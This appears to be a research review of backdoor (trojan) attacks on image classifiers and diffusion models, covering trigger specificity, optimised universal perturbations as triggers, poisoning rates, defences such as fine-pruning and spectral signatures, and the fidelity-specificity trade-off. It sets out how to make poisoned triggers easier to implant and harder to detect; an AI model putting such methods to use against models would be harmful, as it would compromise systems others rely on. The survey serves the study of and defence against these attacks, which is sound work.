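In one part of Mazeika and colleagues' competition, entrants received a trojaned network and had to work out the trigger's location and shape. If another patch activated the trojan equally well, an entrant who found it would have discovered a real weakness but received a low score. The organisers therefore trained their networks to behave normally on inputs with incorrect triggers, and called this property high specificity. This is stricter than requiring unchanged clean accuracy, since the model must also ignore the wrong patterns. The organisers cited Qiao and colleagues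 for the possibility that a trojan attack inserts several triggers by accident.

Low specificity to the trigger is mostly bad for the attacker. An accidental activation may expose the trojan, and other people can take it over. Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020) concluded in *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken* that anyone with access to a tampered model can control it without knowing the original trigger. But low specificity also makes the model harder to repair. After Qiao and colleagues retrained models to ignore a single recovered pattern, the original trigger's ASR ranged from 2.4% to 51.4%, compared with 1.2% to 5.9% after retraining against the whole range of patterns.

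### Which patterns to test

A false activation rate means little without a description of the patterns used to measure it. Sun and colleagues trained trojans into ImageNet classifiers, using a small patch of random colours as the trigger. They then tested the classifiers on three other kinds of patch: random crops from adversarial images, patches produced by the method of Qiao and colleagues, and patches that a person had picked out as suspicious in the adversarial images. The table gives the results for two of these classifiers.

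| Patch | ASR, two classes | ASR, five classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original trigger | 91.6% | 72.6% |
| Random crop | 20.4% | 11.0% |
| Pattern from the method of Qiao and colleagues | 65.3% | 43.6% |
| Patch chosen by a person | 98.8% | 89.2% |

The five-class model's specificity to the trigger is 89% when tested with random crops, but 11% when tested with the most effective patch that a person chose. Random crops indicate how often the trojan might go off by chance, while a deliberate search shows whether someone else could find a way to use it.

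An average false activation rate can also hide the patterns that matter most. If ten of 1,000 test patterns always activate the trojan and the other 990 never do, the false activation rate is 1% and specificity is 99%, but anyone who finds one of the ten can activate the trojan every time. A report should therefore give the highest rate for any single pattern as well as the average.

"Random" also needs defining. The competition's *Tracks* page describes a detector that adds random triggers to images and checks whether the network's outputs shift towards particular classes. According to the page, random triggers activate trojans without specificity "quite frequently", which seems at odds with the low rates for random crops in the table. The likely explanation is that the competition's real triggers were also random arrangements of pixels, so the test patterns resembled them. The crops that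 Sun and colleagues used had no built-in similarity to the trigger.

When a trigger is a physical object, similar objects are the obvious test patterns. In *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, Wenger and colleagues (2020) trained face-recognition models to misidentify anyone wearing a particular accessory. They also photographed people wearing 26 other accessories, including hats, headbands, masks and jewellery. When the trigger was a bandana, more than half of the 26 activated the trojan over 50% of the time. The models distinguished only ten people, so ordinary confusion is unlikely to explain why they identified so many faces as the same person.

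With sunglasses as the trigger, the average rate for the 26 accessories was only 20%, and just one of 15 other pairs of sunglasses activated the trojan at all. This apparent precision was an accident of the training data, in which three of the ten people wore ordinary glasses in their correctly labelled photographs. The models had therefore learned that glasses alone did not indicate the target class. When the researchers removed these three people and retrained the models, all 15 pairs activated the trojan every time, and the average for the other accessories rose above 50%.

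A model learns what to ignore by training on counterexamples, which are correctly labelled inputs that contain something similar to the trigger. Wenger and colleagues confirmed this by adding correctly labelled photographs of people in other bandanas to the training data. False activations fell sharply but did not disappear. Mazeika and colleagues applied the same principle by training their networks on incorrect triggers.

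*Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (Nguyen and Tran, 2020) describes a trojan in which each image has its own trigger. Its "cross-trigger test" adds the trigger made for one image to a different image and checks whether the model still gives the correct answer. On CIFAR-10, the model classified 88.2% of such images correctly, compared with 94.7% of clean images. On traffic signs, the figures were 96.8% and 99.3%.

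Cross-trigger accuracy puts an upper limit on the false activation rate but does not give the exact rate, because a misclassified image need not be assigned to the target class. The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, 9,000 of them from outside the target class, and the model misclassified about 1,180 in the cross-trigger test. If every error had been a non-target image classified as the target class, the false activation rate would be about 13%. The true rate is probably lower, because the model also misclassified about 5% of images without any trigger.

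When a trigger depends on a continuous quantity, such as distance, the hardest cases are those near the boundary of the trigger condition. *CIS-BA* (2025) describes a trojan in object detectors that is triggered by a spatial relation between two objects in a scene. The trojan activated in 0.47% to 3.92% of video frames that did not meet this condition. In the video examined most closely, these false activations came from frames that almost met it, so a test limited to clear non-triggers would have missed them. For triggers made of words, *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) reports that longer combinations reduced false activations on ordinary requests from about 1% to 0.1%.

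The clean-model control from the previous section also applies here, whichever patterns are used, because a large patch may cover the object in the picture and cause even a clean model to predict the target class.

### Specificity to the source class

Some attackers want a trigger to work on only one kind of input, for example on stop signs but not on other traffic signs. Let s be the source class and t the target class, and let T(x) be the input x with the correct trigger added. Take N test inputs z₁, …, z_N that belong to neither class. Then

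specificity to the source class = 1 − (number of zᵢ for which f₁(T(zᵢ)) = t) / N

Specificity can also mean that the correct trigger works only on inputs from a chosen source class. In *Demon in the Variant* (2019), a trojan of this kind made the model classify 97% of triggered source-class images as the target class. The model misclassified only 12.1% of images from other classes with the same trigger, so specificity to the source class was at least 87.9%. It was higher if some of those errors went to classes other than the target.

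With ten equally sized classes, a trojan with those two rates would have an ASR of at most about 22% if the test wrongly included images from all nine non-target classes. The attack would then look like a failure, although it works almost every time on the images the attacker cares about.

The TrojAI programme built such restrictions into many of its test models. A global trigger affected images of every class, while a class-conditional trigger affected images of only one source class. A single model could contain several triggers, each with its own source and target. TrojAI (2020), in *Round4 Is Now Live*, announced that triggers in the new round of its competition could be set to fire only under certain conditions. Place-conditional triggers worked only in one part of the image, such as the lower left of the main object. Colour-conditional triggers worked only in one colour, so a red polygon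 might activate the trojan while a blue one of the same shape did nothing.

If the trigger's definition includes its position and colour, conditions on those properties concern specificity to the trigger, and a red polygon in the wrong corner is a wrong pattern. The class condition, however, depends on the rest of the picture, so the model has to recognise both the trigger and the object to satisfy it.

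A model will not learn such conditions if its training images include the trigger only where it is supposed to work, because treating the polygon alone as the mark of the target class reduces the training loss just as well. TrojAI's researchers therefore also placed triggers on images of other classes and kept the correct labels. They often included triggers that failed some other condition too. These images served the same purpose as the ordinary glasses in the face-recognition experiment, but the researchers added them deliberately.

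### The comparison with medical tests

In medicine, a test's sensitivity is the share of people with a disease who test positive, and its specificity is the share of people without the disease who test negative. A tampered model can be seen as a test for the trigger, with the target class as the positive result. ASR on the intended inputs then corresponds to sensitivity. Images that carry wrong patterns correspond to people without the disease, so specificity to the trigger corresponds to medical specificity.

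The other two meanings fit the same scheme but use different comparison groups. Specificity on clean inputs uses images without any added pattern. It fits the scheme less closely, because Pang and colleagues count every changed answer, not only changes to the target class. Specificity to the source class uses images that carry the correct trigger but belong to the wrong class.

Medical specificity also depends on the comparison group. A test for one infection may give almost no false positives among healthy volunteers but many among patients with a related infection. Testing a trojan only on clean images has the same limitation as trying the medical test only on healthy volunteers.

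Raising specificity often lowers sensitivity. A doctor who requires stronger evidence before calling a result positive will raise fewer false alarms but miss more cases. *Design of intentional backdoors in sequential models* (2019) describes a similar trade-off in trojaned agents that choose a series of actions. Some unintended triggers activated the trojan and made the agents perform worse in normal conditions. The paper suggests that an attacker could avoid this by lowering recall, another name for sensitivity, so that the trojan misses some real triggers.

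As with a medical test, a specificity of 99.9% may not be enough. Suppose one input in 10,000 contains the trigger, and the trojan responds to every trigger and to 0.1% of all other inputs. Among 10,000 inputs, it activates once with the trigger and about ten times without it, so only about one activation in 11 is a true positive. An owner who investigates strange answers would therefore be more likely to discover the trojan through an accidental activation than through an attack.

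### A trojan with three different scores

An attacker trains a ten-class classifier to output "frog" whenever a red square appears in an image. The test set has 1,000 images per class. Accuracy on clean images falls from 95.0% to 94.8%, and the predicted class changes for 60 of the 10,000 images, so specificity on clean inputs is 99.4%. With the red square added, the classifier labels 8,820 of the 9,000 images from other classes as "frog", which gives an ASR of 98%.

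Now someone adds a blue square of the same size to the 9,000 images. The model classifies 6,300 of them as "frog", so the false activation rate for this pattern is 70% and specificity to the trigger is 30%. A user who checked only clean accuracy would see almost nothing wrong, even though a blue sticker would usually activate the trojan. One explanation is that every square in the training data was red, so the model learned to respond to squares in general. Blue squares on correctly labelled training images would have been counterexamples.

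Specificity to the source class applies only if the attacker wanted the trigger to work on some classes and not others, so it does not apply if the red square was supposed to work on every class. If the square was supposed to work only on cats, the measure uses the 8,000 test images that are neither cats nor frogs. At the same success rate of 98%, the model classifies 7,840 of them as "frog", and specificity to the source class is only 2%.

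### Scoring a universal perturbation on a clean model

The same measures apply to a universal perturbation if the perturbation replaces the trigger and a clean model replaces the tampered one. Specificity on clean inputs is then perfect, because the attacker has not changed the model and it gives the same answers to images without the perturbation. This score follows from the definition and does not measure how precise the perturbation is. In the framework of Pang and colleagues, an ordinary adversarial attack is the special case in which the change to the model is zero.

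The evidence on specificity to the trigger is mixed and mostly indirect. In the 2016 experiments by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, random noise fooled CaffeNet on only 10% of images. Specificity measured against noise is therefore roughly 90% or more, since only some of the fooled images could have moved to any one class. But their method for finding universal perturbations can produce many different ones for the same network, and if the test patterns include these, many will probably work about as well as the first. Park and colleagues also found that targeted universal perturbations kept some of their effect after a shift in position, so their exact position matters less than it does for TrojAI's place-conditional triggers.

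Sun and colleagues directly compared clean and tampered models, although they used patches instead of faint perturbations. Volunteers used their method to build patches for classifiers from the TrojAI programme. These patches succeeded on 97% of images with tampered classifiers and 6% with clean ones, while randomly cropped patches succeeded on 8% and 3% respectively. Thus not every suspicious-looking patch fools a clean model. But the volunteers chose distinctive areas of colour by eye and did not search for the strongest possible patch. Brown and colleagues optimised their patches, which did work on clean models.

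Measuring specificity to the source class would require a separate success rate for each class of image. The overall rates in the 2016 experiments and in those by Park and colleagues combine classes, so they do not show how evenly a perturbation works across them. An overall rate can still put an upper limit on specificity. Suppose a targeted perturbation sends 80% of images from nine equally large non-target classes to the target. Even if it works on every image of the attacker's chosen source class, it must work on an average of 77.5% of images from the other eight, so specificity to the source class is at most 22.5%.

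A universal perturbation that works on nearly every input cannot also be limited to certain source classes. A trojan attacker can use counterexamples to train the model to ignore the trigger on other classes, but someone attacking a clean model has to find a perturbation that already fails on them.

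## Universal perturbations deliberately used as triggers

An attacker can compute a universal perturbation on one clean model and then poison another model's training data so that the second model learns to treat the pattern as a trigger. The attacker uses the first model as a stand-in because the victim's model is usually inaccessible and may not exist yet. In experiments since 2018, such triggers have often needed fewer poisoned examples than arbitrary patterns. Few of these experiments measured how much of the effect the perturbation would have had without poisoning.

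### Why an optimised trigger is easy to learn

*Efficient Backdoor Attacks for Deep Neural Networks in Real-world Scenarios* (2023) credits Xia and co-workers with the basic argument, which is that strengthening a flaw a model already has is easier than implanting a new one. The last layer of a classifier shows what this means in numbers. By that stage the network has turned the input x into a list of features, φ(x), and it scores each class k by multiplying those features by the class's own weights, wₖ. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *IU*, write d for the average change that a trigger makes to the features. The trigger then raises the score of the target class t, relative to another class k, by

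Δₖ = (wₜ − wₖ) · d

The prediction changes only if this shift exceeds the lead the correct class had without the trigger. Suppose that lead is 8 points. An arbitrary sticker might barely shift a clean model's scores, so training would have to create nearly the whole effect. A universal perturbation aimed at class t might already shift them by 6 points, so training would only have to add slightly more than 2.

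Many victims train their models from scratch, however, and a network with random weights has no existing flaw to strengthen. The argument then depends on separately trained models developing similar weaknesses. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that they partly do, since perturbations computed for one network also fooled others. If ordinary training would have made the victim somewhat sensitive to the pattern anyway, the poisoned examples reinforce that sensitivity as it develops.

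Liao, Zhong and colleagues (2018), in *Backdoor Embedding in Convolutional Neural Network Models via Invisible Perturbation*, compared an arbitrary and an optimised trigger of the same strength. They used photographs of German traffic signs in 43 classes and changed the labels of the poisoned images. The arbitrary trigger was a faint, regular grid of dots, and the optimised one was a perturbation computed on a stand-in network with a different design from the victim's. The table gives the average ASR over five pairs of source and target signs.

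| Source of the poisoned images | Number of poisoned images | ASR, dot grid | ASR, optimised perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The victim's training set | 4,000 | 72.1% | 94.8% |
| The victim's training set | 10,000 | 88.2% | 97.6% |
| Separate photographs | 4,000 | 22.0% | 88.1% |
| Separate photographs | 10,000 | 50.9% | 91.6% |

The poisoned images made up between 1.7% and 4.7% of the training data. Accuracy on clean images fell by 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points with the perturbation and by 0.4 to 1.0 with the grid. The grid's results were erratic (8,000 images from the training set gave a higher ASR than 10,000), so gaps of a few points mean little, but a gap of 66 points is too large to be noise. Liao and colleagues explain this gap by saying that the model already recognises the perturbation implicitly, so it can learn the trigger from a less varied set of examples. When they made both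 patterns stronger, the perturbation's ASR rose steadily while the grid's fluctuated, as one would expect if only the perturbation points towards the target class.

The advantage disappeared on easier tasks. With handwritten digits, the faintest possible grid reached an ASR of nearly 100% after ten poisoned images. For one pair of CIFAR-10 classes, both patterns exceeded 98%. Optimising the trigger therefore helps most when an arbitrary one would be hard for the model to learn.

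### Poisoned examples with correct labels

In clean-label attacks, the model can learn the ordinary features of the poisoned images instead of the trigger. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Madry, 2019) addresses this problem. An optimised trigger starts with an advantage because it already raises a network's score for the target class.

In *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks on Video Recognition Models* (2020), Zhao, Ma and colleagues found that an optimised trigger worked far better than a fixed one on video. The ASR of Turner and colleagues' attack, which used a fixed trigger, fell as the data became more difficult, from 78.2% on CIFAR-10 to 43.7% on CIFAR-100 and 1.1% on UCF-101, a collection of video clips of 101 human actions with large frames and only about 100 training clips per class. Replacing the fixed trigger with a small patch optimised on a clean model raised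 the ASR on UCF-101 to 82.2%, with the same share of clips poisoned (30% of the target class, or 0.3% of all the data). Across ten target classes, the ASR ranged from 70.2% to 91.3% with the optimised patch, compared with 0.0% to 3.8% for the earlier attack. Zhao and colleagues report no obvious fall in accuracy on clean clips, which was 91.5% for the untampered model.

Both attacks also added faint noise to the poisoned clips to obscure their ordinary content, so the researchers tested the effects of the patch and the noise separately. Without the noise, the optimised patch had an ASR of 61.1%, a fixed patch 0.0% and a patch of random colours 2.2%. With the noise, the optimised patch reached 82.2% and the other two had an ASR of zero. Most of the improvement therefore came from the choice of pattern.

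The ASR stayed above 60% when between 20% and 70% of the target class was poisoned, but dropped to almost zero when every clip in the class carried the patch. One would expect the opposite with an arbitrary trigger, since the patch would then identify the class perfectly. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the optimised patch works because it reflects ordinary features of the target class, and that a model trained without clean examples doesn't learn those features. They did not test this explanation directly, but it fits the idea that the trojan builds on normal recognition.

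### TUAP and the effect of defences

*AdvDoor* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2021) gave the changed-label version its usual name, targeted universal adversarial perturbation (TUAP), and reported an ASR of around 98%. Lederer and colleagues report that TUAP reached an ASR of 96% to 100% on CIFAR-10 without affecting accuracy on clean images.

Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, tested whether defences that work against a plain square trigger also work against a universal perturbation. They poisoned 25% of the CIFAR-10 training images, relabelled them "deer" and trained two networks, VGG-19 and ResNet-34. Both triggers reached an ASR of 100% on both networks, so the experiment can't show which was easier to learn. The table gives the results after each defence, with VGG-19 first and ResNet-34 second.

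| Defence | Square: ASR | Square: clean accuracy | Perturbation: ASR | Perturbation: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% / 100% | 91.9% / 94.1% | 100% / 100% | 89.9% / 93.9% |
| Mirroring the image | 1.1% / 0.8% | 91.0% / 93.6% | 3.6% / 0.7% | 88.9% / 93.6% |
| Shrinking the image and padding its edges | 1.6% / 1.5% | 87.6% / 91.4% | 12.4% / 6.2% | 85.0% / 91.5% |
| Rebuilding the image with an autoencoder | 2.1% / 2.7% | 86.4% / 87.5% | 11.6% / 4.5% | 84.0% / 85.9% |
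| Fine-pruning | 0.7% / 0% | 91.3% / 92.1% | 0% / 1.6% | 46.9% / 87.8% |

Mirroring the image takes almost no computation and removed nearly all of the perturbation's effect. Shrinking the image or passing it through an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it, left somewhat more of the perturbation's effect than of the square's. Methods based on trigger inversion did much worse against the perturbation than against the square, probably because diffuse noise is harder for them to reconstruct than a compact square.

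Fine-pruning removes neurons that seem unnecessary for normal behaviour. On VGG-19 it eliminated the trojan but also reduced clean accuracy to 46.9%. Li and colleagues argue that the perturbation uses all of the network's neurons, including those needed for ordinary recognition, so removing the trojan damages recognition too. The ResNet-34 result doesn't fit this explanation well, because fine-pruning lowered the ASR to 1.6% and left accuracy at 87.8%. That accuracy is below the 92.1% for the square, but the defence still largely worked.

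Inspecting the training data can also help detect these attacks. Zhao and colleagues applied spectral signatures, a method that looks for examples whose internal features stand out from the rest of their class. It removed 28 of the 30 poisoned clips and only 2 of the 71 clean ones. When the poisoned clips contained the noise but no patch, it removed 12 of 30. The strong response that makes an optimised trigger effective may therefore also make the poisoned examples easier to detect.

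### TUAP with correct labels

In 2023, Lederer and colleagues tested whether TUAP would still work if the labels stayed correct. With 1% of the training images poisoned, the simple version had an average ASR of 82.4% on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, 94.1% with MobileNetV2 and 96.3% with VGG11. The average was lower on handwritten digits, and the attack did very poorly on some pairs of digits. Following the reasoning of Turner and colleagues, they attribute the failures to target classes whose ordinary features are so easy to learn that the model relies little on the trigger.

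They therefore chose the changes to the poisoned images so that training on them would also lower the attacker's loss. This raised the ASR to 90.7% on ResNet-18, to about 98.5% on the other two networks, and from 78.7% to 97.0% on the digits. Clean accuracy differed by at most about 0.3 points between the two versions. A preliminary test on ten ImageNet classes, with only one pair of classes, gave an ASR of 76%.

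To isolate the effect of optimising the trigger, Lederer and colleagues kept the same poisoning method and compared a plain patch with an optimised one of the same size. The optimised patch raised the ASR from 57.4% to 95.9% on ResNet-18, from 25.3% to 97.4% on VGG11 and from 15.0% to 41.7% on MobileNetV2. They found that the attack succeeded where the search for a universal patch on the stand-in had succeeded, and that this search had gone poorly on MobileNetV2. This supports the idea of a head start, and it also means that the highest success rates may come from the patterns that were already the most effective without poisoning.

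### A classifier's perturbation in an image generator

Diffusion models generate pictures by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. In a trojaned diffusion model, the attacker adds a trigger to the starting noise, which makes the model produce one particular picture. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered noise samples that lead to that picture.

*UIBDiffusion* (Han, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) used a perturbation optimised to fool an image classifier as the trigger for diffusion models. With 5% of the CIFAR-10 training data poisoned, the attack success rate was 100%, compared with 56% for VillanDiffusion, an earlier attack whose trigger was a visible picture of glasses. At poisoning rates of 10% and above, the two attacks reproduced the attacker's chosen picture about equally well. Images generated from ordinary noise were comparable in quality to those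 from a clean model.

The head-start argument does not explain this result. A generator of this kind doesn't sort images into classes, so it has no tendency towards the attacker's picture that a classifier's perturbation could exploit. Han and colleagues propose instead that the trigger shifts the distribution of the starting noise far enough for the model to learn separate behaviour for it. A universal perturbation made with the 2016 method caused only a slight shift, and its ASR was 43.75%. Fooling a classifier is evidently not enough to make a good trigger here, and it may not be necessary. A random pattern that shifted the noise as far as their trigger does could test this.

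### One perturbation for each of 1,000 classes

In the most recent of these experiments, again with a classifier, Lin and colleagues built a "universal backdoor", which Schneider and colleagues define as a trojan with a different trigger for every target class. They used 1,000 faint perturbations instead of visible patterns, one for each ImageNet class. Related classes got related perturbations, so that poisoned examples for one class would also help the attack on similar classes. They changed the labels of the poisoned images and trained a ResNet-18.

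| Share of training data poisoned | Average ASR, faint perturbations | Average ASR, visible triggers as in Schneider and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0.16% | 72.0% | 0.4% |
| 0.39% | 85.8% | 74.9% |
| 0.62% | 93.8% | 92.9% |
| 0.86% | 94.4% | 94.3% |

Clean accuracy stayed within 0.1 percentage points of the clean model's 69.71%. The paper's abstract gives an attack success rate of 91.3% at a poisoning rate of 0.16%, but the detailed results show 72.0% at that rate and 91.3% for one setting at 0.62%.

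The comparison at 0.16%, or two poisoned images per class, needs caution. Schneider and colleagues reported an ASR of 80.1% at that rate, far above the 0.4% in the table. Lin and colleagues used the blended version of the earlier triggers, which may explain part of the gap, as may differences in training. The new triggers are much harder to see than the earlier ones, but they are not more effective when compared with the original 80.1%.

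The averages also include classes on which the attack often failed. In one test, ASR was at least 95% for 643 of the 1,000 target classes but below 50% for 45. The attack did poorly on CIFAR-10, with an ASR of 23.3% at a poisoning rate of 0.16% and 72.0% at 0.62%. Lin and colleagues think ten classes are too few for the triggers to reinforce each other. The true rates may be even lower, because their formula counts images that already belong to the target class. If they applied the formula as written, an ASR of 23.3% means the attack worked on about 15% of images from other classes.

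Their results also qualify the head-start argument. When they removed the links between classes and required very faint triggers, the ASR was only 1.1% even after poisoning, compared with 82.0% when they kept the links. When a different kind of network generated the triggers, the ASR was 0.08%. They report that in such cases, success on the stand-in during optimisation did not carry over to the poisoned model.

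They also derive a guarantee from the shifts Δₖ. If S is the average shift divided by its spread across the K − 1 other classes, the ASR should be at least

1 − (K − 1) · exp(−S²/2)

For one set of triggers, S was 6.19, which would guarantee an attack success rate (ASR) above 99.999%, but the measured ASR was 91.3%. This is probably because the proof counts any positive shift as a success, while a real image changes class only if the shift exceeds the correct class's lead.

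### How much the tampering adds

The table shows which papers measured the trigger on a clean model and which tried patterns other than the intended trigger.

| Experiment | Trigger on a clean model | Other patterns on the tampered model |
|---|---|---|
| Liao and colleagues | Only with a much looser limit on the pattern's size | Blurred and noisy versions |
| Zhao and colleagues | No rate given | None |
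| Li and colleagues | No rate given | Mirrored and shrunken versions |
| Lederer and colleagues | Lines in a graph, no figures | None |
| Han and colleagues | Output bears no resemblance to the chosen picture | Patterns from trigger inversion |
| Lin and colleagues | No rate given | The triggers for the other 999 classes |

Han and colleagues provide the clearest control. Without poisoning, the similarity between the output and the attacker's picture was 0.00038, on a scale where 1 means identical. They list the same value for three attacks with different triggers, so it may be one measurement repeated. Even so, a clean generator would hardly ever produce one specific picture by chance, so nearly all of the 100% ASR must come from the poisoning.

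Zhao and colleagues give no such figure, so it is unclear how much of their optimised patch's 82.2% ASR comes from the tampering. The results for their fixed and random patches show that arbitrary patches are hard to implant, but they don't settle this question, because the researchers trained separate models for those patches. The paper also reports an ASR of 68.1% with 0.001% of the data poisoned, but that percentage is probably a misprint, so the result is not a reliable substitute for the control. Thirty clips made up 0.3% of the data, so 0.001% would be a tenth of a clip.

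The uncertainty is greatest for Lin and colleagues' result with two poisoned images per class. Their stand-in model had the same design as the victim and was trained on the same dataset, which makes a perturbation more likely to work without poisoning. But some of their optimised triggers failed almost completely even after poisoning, so a strong effect without it is not certain. Testing the 1,000 perturbations on a separately trained clean ResNet-18 would show how well they work without poisoning.

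Some results add to the evidence on specificity to the trigger because they also serve as tests of wrong patterns. Mirroring an image mainly changes the trigger, since a mirrored photograph of a dog still shows a dog. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, the mirrored perturbation had an ASR of 3.6% on one network and 0.7% on the other, so specificity against that pattern was 96.4% and 99.3%. They also studied small changes in position and colour, but only for the plain square, whose ASR fell from 100% to below 50% when it was moved by two or three pixels.

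Lin and colleagues' triggers can be used to test one another's specificity, since each is a wrong pattern for the other triggers' classes. At the highest poisoning rate, the model assigned an average of 94.4% of images carrying a trigger to that trigger's class, which leaves at most 5.6% for the other 999 classes combined. The false activation rate therefore averages less than 0.01% per class. This is an easy test, however, because the model had learned to link each trigger to a different class.

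A harder test would apply a second universal perturbation, computed separately for the same target class, to both the tampered model and a clean one. Many different perturbations can fool the same clean network, and training that strengthens the response to one may strengthen the response to others. None of these papers reports such a test. If the second perturbation worked much better on the tampered model, the attacker would have increased a general weakness instead of adding a response to one particular pattern.

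### What the attacker gives up

An attacker who uses an optimised trigger cannot choose its appearance. An arbitrary trigger can be a yellow note or a pair of sunglasses, which people can carry into a scene without attracting attention. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that triggers based on adversarial perturbations work only when the attacker can alter the digital image. That limit applies to faint perturbations. An optimised patch could in principle be printed, as Brown and colleagues did with theirs, but people would be able to see it.

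The trigger also depends on the stand-in network. Lederer and colleagues tested every combination of three networks on CIFAR-10, and the table gives the average attack success rate (ASR) for each.

| Stand-in | Victim: ResNet-18 | Victim: VGG11 | Victim: MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 90.7% | 81.6% | 90.9% |
| VGG11 | 77.0% | 98.5% | 95.6% |
| MobileNetV2 | 32.4% | 77.5% | 98.5% |

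A stand-in model usually works best when it has the same architecture as the victim, but the loss from using a different one varies. MobileNetV2 was a poor stand-in for ResNet-18, while ResNet-18 was a good one for MobileNetV2. An attacker who doesn't know the victim's architecture can't tell in advance how well a given stand-in will work.

The ASR fell more when the victim network's design differed more from that of the network used to compute the perturbation. The perturbations that Lin and colleagues computed on ResNet-18 worked slightly better on ResNet-50, a larger network of the same family, with an ASR of 79.4% at the lowest poisoning rate. On a vision transformer, which has a different architecture, the ASR was 5.1% at that rate and 75.4% at a poisoning rate of 0.62%. The ASR also fell when the victim used a different kind of input. A patch that Zhao and colleagues optimised on colour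 frames had an ASR of 68.5% on a network that analysed colour and 15.2% on one that analysed the motion between frames.

Building the stand-in requires data as well. *Efficient Backdoor Attacks* points out that the stand-in is usually trained on the victim's whole training set, which an attacker who contributes only part of the data doesn't have. The paper instead uses CLIP, a publicly available model trained on images and their captions. The traffic-sign results suggest that lacking the victim's data is only a modest obstacle when similar data are easy to find, since using separate photographs lowered the perturbation's ASR by only about six points.

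Image processing can weaken an optimised pattern. Liao and colleagues blurred the test images, which lowered clean accuracy by about 1%. The dot grid stayed almost as effective, but the perturbation's ASR fell by 34.6%, probably because blurring destroys the fine structure that pushes images towards the target class. An attacker who expects such processing can prepare for it, and one who also controls the victim's training can adjust the pattern and the model together.

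## Trading changes to the input against changes to the model

In *A Tale of Evil Twins*, Pang and colleagues use one optimisation problem to limit both the loss of fidelity from changing the input and the loss of specificity on clean inputs from changing the model. They found that accepting slightly more of one loss can greatly reduce the other. But their main experiments attacked one image at a time, while a trojan trigger has to work on many.

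### One objective for several attacks

Let x₀ be an original input, θ₀ the original model's weights and T the set of inputs the attacker wants the model to misclassify. The loss ℓ(x, t; θ) is low when a model with weights θ gives the target class t a high probability on input x. The attacker's problem is then

min over θ in F_δ(θ₀) of the average over x₀ in T of [ min over x in F_ε(x₀) of ℓ(x, t; θ) ]

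The set F_ε(x₀) contains the inputs within a distance ε of x₀, so ε limits the loss of fidelity. The set F_δ(θ₀) contains the models whose outputs on a reference set differ from those of the original model θ₀ by at most δ on average, so δ limits the loss of specificity. The inner minimization finds the best altered version of each input for a given model, and the outer minimization finds the best model.

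Several attacks are special cases of this problem:

| Restriction | Attack |
|---|---|
| δ = 0 and a single input in T | An adversarial example: only the input changes |
| ε = 0 | Poisoning: only the model changes, and it misclassifies chosen inputs that nobody has altered |
| The same change r for every input, and one target class | A trojan with trigger r |
| The same change r for every input, one target class and δ = 0 | A targeted universal perturbation on a clean model |

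Pang and colleagues list the first three. The last follows from setting δ to zero for a trojan, so within this framework a trigger and a targeted universal perturbation differ only in whether the attacker may change the model. Using one pattern for all images limits the attack, because for the same ε and δ it can't achieve a lower loss than choosing a pattern for each image separately.

The attacker wants success, fidelity and specificity, and can easily achieve any two. Leaving the input and the model unchanged gives perfect fidelity and specificity but no success. To succeed, the attacker must give up some fidelity, some specificity or both, and the experiments measured how much of one the attacker must give up to keep more of the other.

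### The exchange rate in experiments

Pang and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a 20-class subset of ImageNet, the ISIC collection of skin-lesion photographs in seven disease categories, and GTSRB, a set of traffic-sign photographs in 43 classes. The clean models' accuracy ranged from 88.2% on ISIC to 99.1% on GTSRB. For each attacked image, they picked a target class at random and required the attack to reach a set confidence, usually 0.9. They compared changing only the input, changing only the model, and changing both by optimizing each in turn while holding the other fixed. They measured fidelity loss as the largest change to any single pixel value.

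Normalising the two losses puts them on a common scale. A normalised fidelity loss of 1 is the change to the input that the attack needs when it changes only the input. A normalised specificity loss of 1 is the damage to predictions on other inputs when the attack changes only the model. If one kind of change could replace the other at a constant rate, the two normalised losses would always add up to 1.

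The measured sums were much lower. On GTSRB, raising the fidelity loss from 0 to 0.05 cut the specificity loss by more than 0.48. On CIFAR-10, raising the specificity loss from 0 to 0.1 cut the fidelity loss by 0.37 (the paper prints "specificity loss" for both quantities, evidently by mistake). Pang and colleagues call this the leverage effect. It was stronger when they required the model to be more confident in the wrong answer. It was strongest on GTSRB, perhaps because that model was the most accurate and had the most classes.

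The reductions in loss look smaller in absolute terms. Changing only the model caused a loss of 0.27% on GTSRB, so a reduction of 0.48 on the normalised scale is about 0.13 percentage points, or 13 images in 10,000. The trade matters more on the ImageNet subset, where changing only the model caused a loss about 14 times as large.

Pang and colleagues also argue that a very favourable rate in one direction implies a very favourable rate in the other, which is not quite right. To reach the GTSRB point, an attacker who starts from a pure model attack reduces specificity loss by 0.48 and adds 0.05 of fidelity loss, a ratio of 9.6. An attacker who starts from a pure input attack reduces fidelity loss by 0.95 and adds 0.52 of specificity loss, a ratio of only 1.8. Whenever the two losses add up to less than 1, moving in either direction reduces one loss by more than it increases the other, but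 the ratio can be large in one direction and modest in the other.

Pang and colleagues also fixed the fidelity and specificity losses and measured the model's average confidence in the incorrect target class. On ISIC, changing only the input at a fidelity loss of 0.2 gave a confidence of about 0.25. Changing only the model at a specificity loss of 0.2 gave about 0.4. Changing both, with each loss at 0.2, gave more than 0.8. They call this the amplification effect.

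However, the joint attack was allowed to change both the input and the model, while each of the other attacks could change only one. Some of its advantage would probably remain if the attacker computed the two changes separately and then combined them. Running that combination as a control would show how much of the gain comes from fitting the changes to each other.

This trade-off also affects defence. Attacks that changed the input more and the model less were easier to detect by inspecting inputs but harder to detect by inspecting models.

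### Why a small change to the input can save so much

Pang and colleagues explain the leverage effect with a geometric model. Suppose there are two classes and the clean model's decision boundary is flat near x₀, at a distance h. If the attacker doesn't change x₀, the tampered model's boundary must bulge out to reach it. The bulge is a spherical cap of height h, the part of a sphere cut off by a plane. The sphere's radius r is the smallest the network can produce, since a tighter curve encloses fewer other inputs.

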